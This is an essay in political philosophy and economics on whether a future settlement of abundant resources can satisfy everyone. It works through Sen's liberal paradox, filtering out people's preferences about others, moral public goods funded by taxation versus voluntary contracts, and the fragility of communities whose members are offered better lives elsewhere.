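Many moral philosophers would ignore the wish to rank above others. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who thought society should generally give people what they want, made an exception for sadism, envy, resentment and malice. If B is unhappy with 100 units only because A has 900, it seems wrong to destroy A's wealth to make B feel better. Counting such feelings would also reward people for having them.

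The case is weaker if B only wants not to be below anyone. Equal shares would satisfy that wish for everyone, whereas no division can put both A and B on top. The formula gives both wishes the same *a*, but someone who objects to being treated as an inferior has a much better complaint than someone who is upset that he no longer has inferiors. Someone who can't afford a home because richer people have outbid her has a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing herself with others.

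Leaving out the wish to outrank others is therefore defensible as a view of what people owe one another. But it conflicts with the Pareto test, which relies on each party's own judgement of whether they are better off. It is also a poor basis for predicting who will keep the peace. A leader who commands an army and cares only about being ahead of a rival has no reason to protect growth that the two would share equally.

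## Can a settlement satisfy people who care how everyone else lives?

People can care how others live without comparing those lives with their own. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torture a digital mind objects wherever the computer is. A believer who wants everyone saved will not be content with a galaxy of fellow believers while people in the next galaxy remain unsaved. A total utilitarian regrets the happy lives that an empty galaxy could have held, whoever owns it. Giving each of these people their own territory would do little to satisfy them, because they are mostly worried about what happens outside it.

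Moorhouse and MacAskill list features of today's world that people with different moral views see as catastrophes. Many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists object to capitalism wherever it exists. None of them is complaining about their own share of resources, so a larger share wouldn't satisfy them.

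Even a mild concern for animals could leave the vegetarian who wants every slaughterhouse closed worse off as the world grows richer. Suppose her utility is

ln(own wealth) − *k* × cruelty,

where the total cruelty to animals today is 1. If her wealth and the cruelty both grow a thousandfold, she gains 6.91 from the wealth and loses 999*k* from the cruelty, so she is worse off if *k* is more than about 0.007. Someone with that *k* would give up only 0.7 per cent of her wealth today to end all cruelty to animals, so she is hardly a fanatic. People can eat only so much meat, which may stop farming from growing a thousandfold. But companies might find work for any number of digital minds.

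Dividing up space has the same problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, might want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. Others would think this wasted almost everything of value. If they split the galaxies equally, each group would regard the other's half as a disaster.

### Sen's liberal paradox

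The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that respect for private choices can conflict with the *Pareto principle*, the rule that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. In his example, Prude disapproves of pornography, Lewd enjoys it, and there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank the possible outcomes as follows:

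| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

Suppose society lets each man decide what he himself reads, and also follows the Pareto principle. It then has to accept three judgements:

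- Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
- Whether Lewd or nobody reads the book is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too.

These judgements form a cycle. Nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, which is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it. Whichever option society chooses, another is better according to one of its own rules.

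Sen's theorem shows more generally that no method of ranking outcomes can accept whatever preferences people have, follow the Pareto principle and also give at least two people the final say over one private choice each. That is very little liberty, and any method that grants more faces the same problem. The problem also doesn't depend on Sen's definition of freedom. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, found a version of it in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them.

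A settlement between groups could run into the same trouble. Imagine that A's members create digital minds and delete them after a day's work, while B's members create digital soldiers to fight in re-enactments of old battles. Each group is appalled by the other. Each values its own practice at 1 and an end to the other's at 3:

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| Only A stops | 0 | 4 |
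| Only B stops | 4 | 0 |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |

If each group controls its own territory, both will continue, because stopping leaves a group worse off by 1 whatever the other does. But both would prefer that both stopped. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for both. Here, a charter could not guarantee both that each group controls its own territory and that the groups never settle for an outcome when everyone prefers another.

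The conflict disappears if each group values its own practice more than ending the other's. Suppose each values its own practice at 1 and ending the other's at *e*. If *e* is below 1, both groups would rather continue than have both practices end, so the charter can provide both liberty and Pareto efficiency.

Some critics think Sen misdescribed liberty. According to an essay on Econlib, his mistake is to treat an individual's choice as the choice of the whole society. The philosopher Robert Nozick had similarly argued that rights don't rank outcomes, but instead remove some options from society's control and leave it to choose among the rest. This avoids the logical contradiction, but the outcome is still inefficient because Lewd reads the book when both men would have preferred Prude to read it.

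### Trading rights away

Prude and Lewd could solve their problem with a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Holbo (2009) argues in *Lewd and Prude* that such a contract is consistent with liberalism, since both men are using their freedom to make contracts, however silly the result. Groups A and B could likewise agree to end both practices, and each would gain 2.

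Sen doubted this solution in his later work. The contract would be hard to enforce, because Prude would be tempted to turn the pages without reading and Lewd to borrow another copy. Somebody would have to watch them at home, which would itself infringe their liberty. A commenter on Holbo's post similarly objected that if Lewd broke the agreement, the state would have to punish him for reading a book. Holbo replied that liberals have always known the state would enforce some foolish contracts, and that it can refuse to enforce the worst, such as a contract to become a slave.

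Sen also questioned whether the two men should want such a contract. Prude may wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book but not want to act on that wish, because he thinks what Lewd reads is none of his business. Sen hoped that liberty would depend more on this kind of mutual respect than on any rule for adding up preferences. That hope is attractive for books but less so when the private matter is a digital soldier's pain, because few people would praise A for deciding that B's treatment of its soldiers was none of A's business.

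AI inspectors might enforce such contracts without prying into anything else. But before anyone can trade rights, someone has to assign them. A can sell its promise to stop deleting digital minds only if it had a right to delete them, and the minds might reasonably dispute that right.

A contract can benefit everyone who signs it and still harm others. In *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), the economist Kaushik Basu looks for general rules about when a state may override a voluntary contract, while staying within the Pareto framework. Digital workers suggest one possible reason to override such contracts. If one mind agrees to be deleted at the end of a job in return for the chance to exist for a day, it may be better off by its own judgement. But if every mind can make that offer, employers may stop hiring minds that refuse, which would leave those that want longer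 lives worse off.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

Another way to avoid Sen's paradox is to ignore what Prude and Lewd want for each other. That leaves only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it. If Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, neither has grounds for complaint.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal preferences*, about what someone will have or do themselves, from *external preferences*, about what other people will have or do. He thought that counting external preferences in a utilitarian calculation could amount to counting some people twice. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If there are ten swimmers, ten theatregoers and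 five admirers, the pool wins by 15 to 10. Equal numbers would use each building, so each swimmer in effect counts for one and a half people.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody has voted twice. Each of the five admirers has one preference, which Dworkin would count as zero. Dworkin's example also depends on a choice that mainly affects the people who use the building. It would be strange to say that someone who votes against torture gives the victims an extra vote.

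John Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy and malice was narrower, and it would leave the vegetarian's preference in place. He later proposed excluding all preferences about other people's lives, including kind ones, because otherwise people with many well-wishers would count for more than people with few. That worry is sensible when dividing grain or money, but the broader exclusion would also remove a parent's hope that strangers' children will not starve.

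In an essay on "laundering preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to justify filtering by appealing to what people themselves want. He pointed out that people often have desires they would rather not have, as many smokers do. They also censor themselves when they argue in public, because they would be embarrassed to give spite as a reason for a law. A society that ignores such desires may therefore be respecting its members' own judgement. This argument works well against spite, but not against the preferences of missionaries or opponents of animal farming, who are proud of those preferences and will defend them in public.

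Other filters exclude preferences that seem unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom mention the philosophers' example of someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Some theories of wellbeing would disregard this person's wish. But rival moral groups often consider each other's deepest commitments unreasonable, so they are unlikely to agree on who should apply this test.

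Filtering faces a deeper difficulty with digital minds, because nobody can apply Dworkin's filter before deciding whether they are "other people", and A and B disagree about exactly that. If A's deleted workers have interests that count, we can count those interests directly and don't need B's disapproval to protect them. If they don't, B's objection looks like meddling in A's private affairs, and the filter removes it. The filter may exclude the objections of the only people who would speak for beings that take no part in bargaining.

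### A choice between two bad rules

If a settlement counts people's preferences about how others live, very few changes will be Pareto improvements. Suppose each of 20 groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting on principle to any proposed change. Only 12 per cent of changes would satisfy all 20. With 100 such groups, fewer than one change in 30,000 would satisfy them all.

Excluding preferences about how other people live makes agreement much easier, but then "everyone is better off" covers only the parts of life that the designers consider each person's own business. Liberals might be happy with that. A believer who cares more about the souls of strangers than about her own comfort would be right to say that the designers had judged her better off without asking her what mattered to her.

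Defenders of the filter could reply that it isn't a purely liberal judgement, because every view gains from it. The filter stops the believer from converting her neighbours by force, but it also stops them from forcing her to abandon her faith. Much of the historical case for religious toleration took this form. After long wars that neither side could win, Catholics and Protestants each had reason to prefer living beside heretics to fighting them.

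This defence depends on what people would get without toleration, and on how much they care about each other's lives. Return to A and B, and suppose that whoever wins a war keeps its own practice and ends the other's, while the loser gets neither wish. The winner scores 1 + *e* and the loser scores 0. Under toleration, each scores 1. Leaving aside the costs of war, a group should fight if its chance of winning is above

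1 ÷ (1 + *e*).

If *e* is 0.5, a group needs a 67 per cent chance of winning to prefer fighting to toleration. If *e* is 3, a 25 per cent chance is enough, so two evenly matched groups would both rather fight than tolerate each other. They would do better still if both gave up their practices, but toleration does not lead to that. Mutual tolerance therefore benefits both sides only if the alternative is bad enough, or if each cares more about its own way of life than about the other's.

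Abundance could make toleration harder. If A's wants are limited, growth adds little to the value of its own practice, but growth could let B create a thousand times as many digital soldiers. If A judges the harm by the number of victims, *e* then rises from 3 to 3,000, and A might go to war with a chance of winning as low as one in 3,001. Losses from the war could still deter A, but the gain from toleration would be too small to do so.

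Some people would gain nothing from the exchange. An abolitionist with no unusual practices doesn't need protection from anyone's meddling, so a promise of mutual non-interference only takes away her influence. A group that accepts toleration because it is weak may also abandon it once it becomes strong. John Rawls called such a truce a *modus vivendi*, and thought a stable society needed citizens who supported its principles for moral reasons. The filter would be secure if everyone came to value other people's freedom for its own sake, but they would then have adopted a liberal value, and the filter would no longer be neutral.

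Moorhouse and MacAskill define "easygoing liberalism" as the view that material abundance and individual freedom are enough for a mostly great future, whatever people do with them. They reject it, partly because a free and happy society could still make a terrible mistake about, for example, how to treat digital minds. Meeting everyone's private wants would not reassure people who share that worry.

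### Paying others to stop

Someone who hates a practice can pay other people to give it up. Forethought notes that anyone can buy a caged bird and set it free, or buy a plot in the Amazon to save its trees, and that a campaigner could in theory pay a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. A successful deal is a Pareto improvement even if we count what the parties want for each other, because the person who stops gets paid and the person who pays gets what she wanted.

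Whether a minority can protect digital minds this way depends on the cost of treating them well. Suppose that, out of a total output of 1,000 units, the people who care about digital minds have 10 and everyone else has 990. If decent treatment would cost the majority half a per cent of its output, the minority can cover the loss with 4.95 units and keep 5.05. At 2 per cent, the loss is 19.8 units, which is more than the minority has. Even in the cheaper case, the owners could demand almost all of the minority's 10 units, because the minority could pay that much to stop the suffering.

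Growth doesn't change this calculation if everyone's holdings and the cost of decent treatment grow at the same rate. It does help if better technology makes decent treatment cheaper. For example, if engineers learned to build equally productive minds that didn't suffer, a very small payment might be enough.

A customer who buys a bird to release it gives the bird-catcher a reason to catch another. Digital minds would be far easier to supply, so a seller who learned that people would pay to relieve a million suffering minds could copy a million more. Buyers would therefore need to pay for a permanent end to the practice, with a guarantee that covered future copies and future companies.

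People also object to rewarding those who do wrong. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about two-fifths of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and many had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. A strong argument for the payment is that it helped get abolition through Parliament. But it treated the owners' losses as the ones that needed compensation, and any payment measured from the owners' existing rights will do the same.

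### A short list of universal bans

A settlement could instead forbid a few things everywhere and leave everything else to each group. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, would make it an important part of a consensus policy to prevent the mass production of minds whose lives are far worse than any human life, even if this left humans somewhat worse off. They reason that humanity can thrive without creating such minds, and that people with many different moral views think it extremely important to prevent such misery.

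A ban on inflicting misery is a good candidate for a settlement because so few people want the misery for its own sake. Most would cause it only as a cheap way to get something else, and in a very rich world they could afford another way, so abundance greatly reduces the sacrifice a ban demands. Someone who wants to torture digital minds would still lose from the ban, so it isn't strictly a Pareto improvement. A settlement that included the ban would filter out at least one preference, but on much less controversial grounds than Dworkin's.

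The more questions a charter on digital minds covers, the harder it is to agree on. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways people could wrong digital minds without making them miserable. If death is bad in itself, switching a mind off or altering it too much may be a serious harm. Owning a mind might be wrong even if it enjoys its work. A ban on misery wouldn't settle these questions, or whether digital minds should vote. A charter that settled them all would impose one group's moral view on the rest.

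Somebody would also have to decide which minds the ban covers. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. That gives a clear answer for an exact digital copy of a human mind. It helps less with minds unlike ours, some of which might differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Enforcement would also be intrusive, because inspectors would need access to computers everywhere, and they could misuse that power for other purposes.

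Bans have often spread through pressure rather than consent. Forethought notes that many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The ban made many Mormons worse off by the preferences they held in 1890, but better off by the preferences of their descendants. If a ban can change what people want, later approval is weak evidence that it was fair. A ban on digital minds might win the same approval from people who had grown up without them.

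### What a majority might forbid

A power to ban cruelty everywhere could also be used to ban other things. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could prohibit activities or goods that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that this could happen in a broadly liberal society. Almost every country today bans most recreational drugs, and a future society might ban its most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural or a threat to order.

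Suppose 90 people mildly dislike blissful digital minds and would each pay 1 unit to prevent them. Ten others think such minds are the best thing anyone could create and would each pay 50 units to allow them. A vote would ban the minds 90 to 10, even though the minority would pay 500 units in total to allow them and the majority would pay only 90 to prevent them. If the ten could buy an exemption by giving each of the others 2 units, each of the ten would pay 18 units and be 32 units better off than under the ban, and each of the 90 would be 1 unit better off.

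But a market in exemptions would make the ban on misery worthless, because a rich torturer could buy an exemption too. If nobody can buy an exemption, the ban on misery holds, but the minority has no way to overturn a ban on blissful minds. The settlement would need to treat the two bans differently, so whoever drafts it would have to decide which preferences deserve permanent protection.

Suppose the utilitarians in the Milky Way proposal believe that digital minds can produce a thousand times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources. If the majority banned digital minds in every galaxy, the utilitarians would keep nearly all the territory but lose 99.9 per cent of what it could be worth to them. Limiting the ban to the Milky Way would prevent this loss, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks creating digital minds is wrong wherever it happens.

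A ban on misery alone would suit more people than either a total ban or none. Utilitarians could fill their galaxies with happy minds, and people who care mainly about suffering would have little to fear from them. But the ban would also permit a galaxy of contented servants who belonged to their makers and had never wanted anything else. Someone who thinks owning a mind is always wrong would see that galaxy as a vast system of slavery, and she would not accept it in exchange for her own territory or more wealth.

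## What happens to goods that people can only provide or enjoy together?

People who agree about how the rest of the world should be may still fail to bring it about, because each would rather others contributed the resources. For example, the citizens of a very rich society might all want distant galaxies to be full of flourishing civilisations, yet each use their own galaxies for themselves. Shared ways of life, such as a language or a form of worship, face a different problem. They last only while enough people take part, so anyone who leaves makes them less valuable to those who stay, however rich they all are.

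### A million galaxies

In its 2026 essay on moral public goods, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy for "self-sims" (simulations of themselves) or "consensium" (something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people). Each person values a galaxy of their own self-sims 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places almost no value on other people's self-sims.

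If a million people own one galaxy each, each person might value a galaxy of her own self-sims at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. If everyone makes self-sims, each person scores 1. If everyone switches to consensium, each scores 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by her own judgement, even though her own galaxy now produces something she values a thousand times less.

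Any group of more than 1,000 of the million people gains by switching, and each person in a group of 2,000 would score 2. Hybrid goods become harder to find as more views are involved, but this deal only requires people to share one weak preference.

Forethought's larger example has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*,

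where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what she spends on self-sims, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium. Forethought compares three scenarios:

| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
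| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone buys basics until another dollar of them is worth no more to her than a dollar of self-sims, which happens at $400. She spends the rest on self-sims, because a dollar of consensium adds only five trillionths of a unit of value for her. But if ten billion people agree to match one another, each dollar she contributes buys $10 billion of consensium. That adds 0.05 units, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims, so she cuts her basics to $100 and spends the rest on consensium instead of self-sims.

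With equal shares of $10,000, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505. This is much less than the thousandfold gain in the first example because these people value self-sims five billion times as much as consensium. Ten billion people is therefore only twice the number needed to make the deal worthwhile. If only four billion people shared the money, they would buy no consensium even with perfect coordination. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

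### Why voluntary contracts may fail

Each person does even better if everyone else contributes and she doesn't. In the society of a million, an owner scores 1,000.999 instead of 1,000 if she keeps making self-sims while the others switch. Economists call such a person a *free-rider*. In the larger example, the free-rider gets 755 while everyone else gets 505. If they all follow this reasoning, nobody makes any consensium.

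A cinema can prevent free riding by turning away people who haven't paid. That doesn't work for a moral public good such as ending factory farming, because everyone who wanted it to end gets what they wanted, whether or not they contributed. Praise and blame can persuade people to contribute, but Forethought thinks they work best in communities of no more than hundreds or thousands, which may be too small for anyone to benefit from a deal to contribute.

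People could instead sign an *assurance contract*, which commits them to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels the deal. But this also means that one stubborn or confused person can ruin it. If 1,000 people are each independently 99 per cent likely to sign, all of them will sign about once in 23,000 attempts.

A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on consensium at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 towards consensium. With exactly 900 signatories, that raises $900, which is worth $9 to each person, including those who didn't sign. If exactly 899 others sign, a person therefore gains $8 by signing too. If 900 or more others sign, she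 wastes her dollar by signing, and if fewer than 899 do, her signature changes nothing.

These effects balance when each person has about an 89.5 per cent chance of signing, and the contract then succeeds only a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1 per cent of self-sims, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

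Other designs don't remove the temptation to free-ride. *Dominant assurance contracts* give signatories a small payment if the deal fails, but this doesn't deter a free-rider who hopes the deal will succeed without her. Donation-matching schemes need someone outside the group to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, and thinks one of those might work.

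Better technology may help less than it seems. A superintelligent organiser might predict exactly who would accept a fair offer and make the contract depend on those people alone. But it would leave out anyone who had altered their mind to stop caring about consensium, and if everyone did that, the contract would have no one to include. The organiser could commit in advance to cancelling the deal unless everyone who had ever cared took part, but people might try to alter their minds before it made that commitment.

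### The case for taxation

Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best approach. A tax works because it stops people from letting everyone else pay. In the larger example, each voter would get 505 with a tax that funded consensium and 260 without one, so even very selfish people would vote for it.

Forethought therefore wants many people to share power, but under one government or a fairly small number of governments that can tax them. Millions of independent states would have the same reason to free-ride as individuals do. If one person controlled everything, nobody else could match her spending, and she would buy only basics and simulations of herself.

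A tax isn't a Pareto improvement if some people don't want what it buys. Suppose 10,000 of the million galaxy owners don't value consensium. If the government takes their galaxies to produce it, their scores fall from 1 to 0. Exempting them would barely lower the others' scores, since the remaining 990,000 people would still score 990 each. But then everyone would have a reason to claim indifference, so the government would need a reliable way to find out what people really value.

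The people who control the tax might also choose a narrower good. In another Forethought example, a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as consensium. She would rather coordinate with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people worldwide, because the national deal is worth ten times as much to her. Large groups could also agree on something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. In the model, people's generosity matters less, since anyone who cares enough to join the deal spends the same amount, but their choice of shared good matters much more.

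Forethought describes one way to avoid free-riding without a government, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Suppose the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains vast numbers of people and other minds that make decisions much as we do. If one of us gives a dollar to a good they all value, that is evidence that they will give too, even though nobody can influence or contact them. A dictator could also reason this way, so the approach doesn't require shared power. But it only works if decision-makers treat their choices as evidence about distant strangers, and act on that evidence as if they had caused those strangers' decisions. Many people would reject that reasoning, and a tax doesn't depend on their accepting it.

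### When sharing power doesn't increase spending

The results depend on people giving more when their money does more good. Forethought notes that many people seem to spend a fixed share of their budget on moral causes whatever the price. Even when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others, they rarely cut their own consumption to give more. If each of the million galaxy owners gave a tenth of her galaxy to consensium regardless of what others did, they would produce 100,000 galaxies' worth of it with or without coordination, and spreading power more widely wouldn't change the total.

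Shared power can even reduce spending on the common good if private wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units, and each needs one unit for herself before she will spend anything on consensium. Together they can spend at most 900 units on it. A dictator with the same tastes would need only one unit for herself and could spend the other 999 on consensium.

For the other kinds of diminishing returns that Forethought checked, such as square-root returns, people who coordinate fund more than a dictator would, and people who act separately fund the same or less. Coordination didn't reduce spending in any of these cases, so the argument for coordination is stronger than the argument for sharing power. The comparison with a dictator also assumes that the dictator wants what everyone else wants, which nobody could rely on.

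### Goods that money can't supply

A government can't use taxes to buy a friendship the way it can use them to build new civilisations. *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (Marmor, 2001) distinguishes goods that benefit many people at once from goods that people can only enjoy together. A street light helps everyone who walks past, but it would help one person just as much if she had the street to herself. Nobody can enjoy the conviviality of a party alone, and Marmor puts culture and solidarity in the same group.

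According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, Denise Réaume calls such goods "participatory goods", because the people who take part produce and enjoy them at the same time. Members of a choir, for example, make the music they enjoy, so a patron's money can't replace an absent tenor.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are "irreducibly social". Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains that Taylor excluded national defence because it is good only for what it does for each citizen. Taylor thought culture was different and compared it to a language. Each sentence has a speaker, but nobody could say anything without a shared system of meanings that no individual created. In the same way, people depend on a shared culture to make sense of what they do and to judge whether they are living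 well.

Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, give an example from Taylor's argument. A Neolithic village couldn't build a pyramid because it had too few workers. The villagers couldn't call anyone "sophisticated" either, but more workers wouldn't have helped with that, because the word would have meant nothing in their way of life.

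Taylor's argument shows that people need some culture, but it is less clear that they need the one they have. Someone who gives up her grandparents' language for another still has a language. Marmor also warns, in reply to the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, against confusing a feature of a group with a benefit to it. For example, conviviality is a feature of the party as a whole, but it benefits the guests.

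The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used "collective goods" for features of a whole society, such as tolerance, that benefit its members but cannot be divided among them. Kolliniati (2020), in *Human rights and collective goods*, interprets him as saying that these goods are valuable in themselves and that rights exist to preserve them. She contrasts this with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's reading, in which the rights rest on individuals' interests in having such goods. Even on her reading, Raz would not sacrifice people for a collective good.

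Raz also explained how a group could have a right that none of its members has alone. The members' shared interest in a public good may be strong enough to justify a duty on someone else, even though no single member's interest would be. One speaker of a minority language could hardly require the state to provide courts and schools in it, but 100,000 speakers might. On this view, people who leave a group can weaken the claims of those who remain, because fewer people then share the interest.

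### A community of 100

Suppose a community has 100 members, and belonging is worth a tenth of a unit to each member for every person who stays, including herself. If everyone stays, each gets 10 units and the total is 1,000. Someone outside the community then offers its members money or comforts to leave. He offers the first member 10.05 units and each later member a tenth of a unit less than the one before.

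If they leave in order, each gains 0.05 compared with staying:

| Member who leaves | Offer | Value of staying | Total loss to those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.05 | 10.00 | 9.9 |
| 2nd | 9.95 | 9.90 | 9.8 |
| 50th | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.0 |
| 99th | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 100th | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

By the end, everyone has left and the total has fallen from 1,000 to 510. The first member has 10.05 units, slightly more than before. The other 99 are worse off than at the start, and the last has only 0.15.

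Each member is right to accept the offer. The first can never get more than 10 by staying, so she should accept 10.05 whatever she expects the others to do. Once she has left, the second can never get more than 9.90 by staying, so he should accept 9.95. The same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn. Even if they all foresaw the collapse, none of them would have a reason to refuse.

The first departure benefits one person and harms 99, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. Only the last departure harms nobody. But a rule that required only the consent of the person leaving would allow all 100 departures. A settlement that guaranteed everyone a free choice among attractive new lives could therefore end many communities even if everyone followed its rules.

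Abundance improves the outside offers without making the community any larger. If all the offers double, everyone still leaves, but the total is now 1,020, slightly more than the community was worth. Fifty-one people are better off than they were at the start and 49 are worse off. The winners gain 260.1 units and the losers lose 240.1, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but unless a rule requires them to, the people who leave last are left worse off.

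### Paying people to stay

With the original offers, the community could save itself and avoid a loss of 490 by giving the first member less than a tenth of a unit. If the other 99 members each gave her a thousandth of a unit, she would get 0.099 for staying, which is more than the 0.05 she would gain by leaving. Once she stays, the second member has no reason to leave, because his offer is 9.95 and staying is worth almost 10. The same is true of everyone after him.

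This is a good reply to the claim that free choice inevitably destroys communities, but it depends on the members knowing who is about to leave. If they pay anyone who claims to have a better offer, everyone has a reason to claim one. The payment is also a small public good, so each member would like the other 98 to fund it. And some communities would lose their meaning if people stayed for the money. A congregation, for example, may not want to pay people to worship with it.

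The community could instead forbid people to leave, but that would harm anyone who is unhappy there. In the example, everyone values the community equally. If the first member were instead a woman whose family had forced her into a marriage she hated, the others' loss of 9.9 units wouldn't justify keeping her. They would lose part of their own way of life, so their wish for her to stay would be more than a preference about how someone else lives, but it still wouldn't give them a right to her company.

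Marmor argues that a right to a culture would give other people a duty to share its values, because the culture is a good only while enough people value it. He thinks such a duty is possible but morally objectionable, since choosing what to value is part of what makes someone responsible for her own life. Réaume similarly limits the rights of groups to claims against outsiders, such as a claim that the majority should let a minority keep using its language. *Group rights and shared interests* notes that when a group's right is simply one that its members hold jointly, the group can't use it against those members.

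The danger is greatest in groups that people are born into. A person can leave a golf club, but others may keep treating her as a member of her ethnic group even if she no longer wants to belong to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that rights for such groups strengthen conservative leaders at the expense of dissenters and women. It also mentions the reply that some members might be even worse off under the state's authority.

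Marmor thinks a minority that wants its members to follow a traditional dress code should not force them to, but could subsidise schools or recreation for those who do. He admits that encouragement is hard to distinguish from pressure. A subsidy would put the most pressure on families that couldn't pay for another school. Great wealth would help, because if every member could afford to leave, those who accepted the subsidy would be much more likely to want to follow the dress code.

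### What an AI delegate would need to know

AI delegates could speed up a community's collapse. A delegate that bargained only for its user, like the agents in Anthropic's market, would correctly advise the first member to take the 10.05 units, and a hundred such delegates could dissolve the community in an afternoon.

Preferences can still represent the value of a community. If the delegates asked their users to compare everyone staying with everyone leaving, 99 of the 100 would choose to stay together. The delegates could then arrange the small payment that keeps the first member from leaving. The designers would have to let people express preferences about what happens to the whole group, and let delegates for different people work together.

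A ranking of outcomes can leave out why someone wants them. Suppose a singer asks her AI delegate for a full choir, and it hires 30 strangers who would rather be elsewhere. The delegate has satisfied the preference she stated, but she wanted people who loved the music. She could correct this mistake by stating a more detailed preference, as long as she knew how to describe it.

Taylor's argument raises a problem that describing people's preferences in more detail wouldn't solve. If people get their standards from a shared culture, their preferences depend on the culture they happen to have. A child who grows up after the community has gone may never want the life her grandparents lost, and a delegate that faithfully served her preferences wouldn't count its absence as a loss. Designers could also consult the grandparents, but they would then have to decide how much the wishes of earlier generations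 should count, and the child's preferences wouldn't settle that.

### Does a people's survival matter in itself?

Suppose all 100 members of a community leave, the winners compensate the losers, and everyone is happier than before. Their language dies out, and nobody minds. This is a Pareto improvement, because the Pareto test measures only gains and losses to the parties.

Some philosophers think there could still be a loss. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović holds that groups such as nations and religious communities can have "inherent value", apart from anything they do for their members. He argues that the existing legal right of peoples to govern themselves already presupposes this. Dwight Newman also thinks groups can have interests of their own. A football club, for instance, may have an interest in dropping a weak player who badly wants to stay in the team.

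The football example is weaker than it looks, because the club's interest in winning may matter only to its players and supporters. Michael Hartney defends the opposing view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value", so a community is valuable only for what it contributes to those lives. Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that organised groups can act and hold rights, but think they should have only rights that benefit individuals.

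Hartney and Jovanović might disagree about one of Marmor's examples. Marmor writes that Yiddish culture is almost extinct, and that no distinct minority in any liberal country still practises it, as opposed to just speaking the language. He concludes that nobody has a right to it. Many Hasidic Jews who speak Yiddish every day might dispute his description. But if he were right about the facts, Hartney could say that the loss was bad for the people who had cared about the culture and that nothing else needed saving. For Jovanović, the end of the culture might be a loss even if everyone had stopped caring about it.

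Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, takes a position between these. He argues that groups matter because of the individuals in them, but that what people do together can sometimes be good in itself, which bears on which groups to keep. This explains why the end of a great musical tradition might be regrettable even if every musician had found something she liked better, though it doesn't imply that anyone should have made them keep playing.

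A settlement can take account of this value as long as somebody still holds it. Outsiders may care whether a language survives, and Raz thought such interests could help to justify a group's rights. If many people each cared a little, the language's survival would be a moral public good, and taxes could pay for teachers, broadcasts and schools, but they could not make children want to speak the language to one another.

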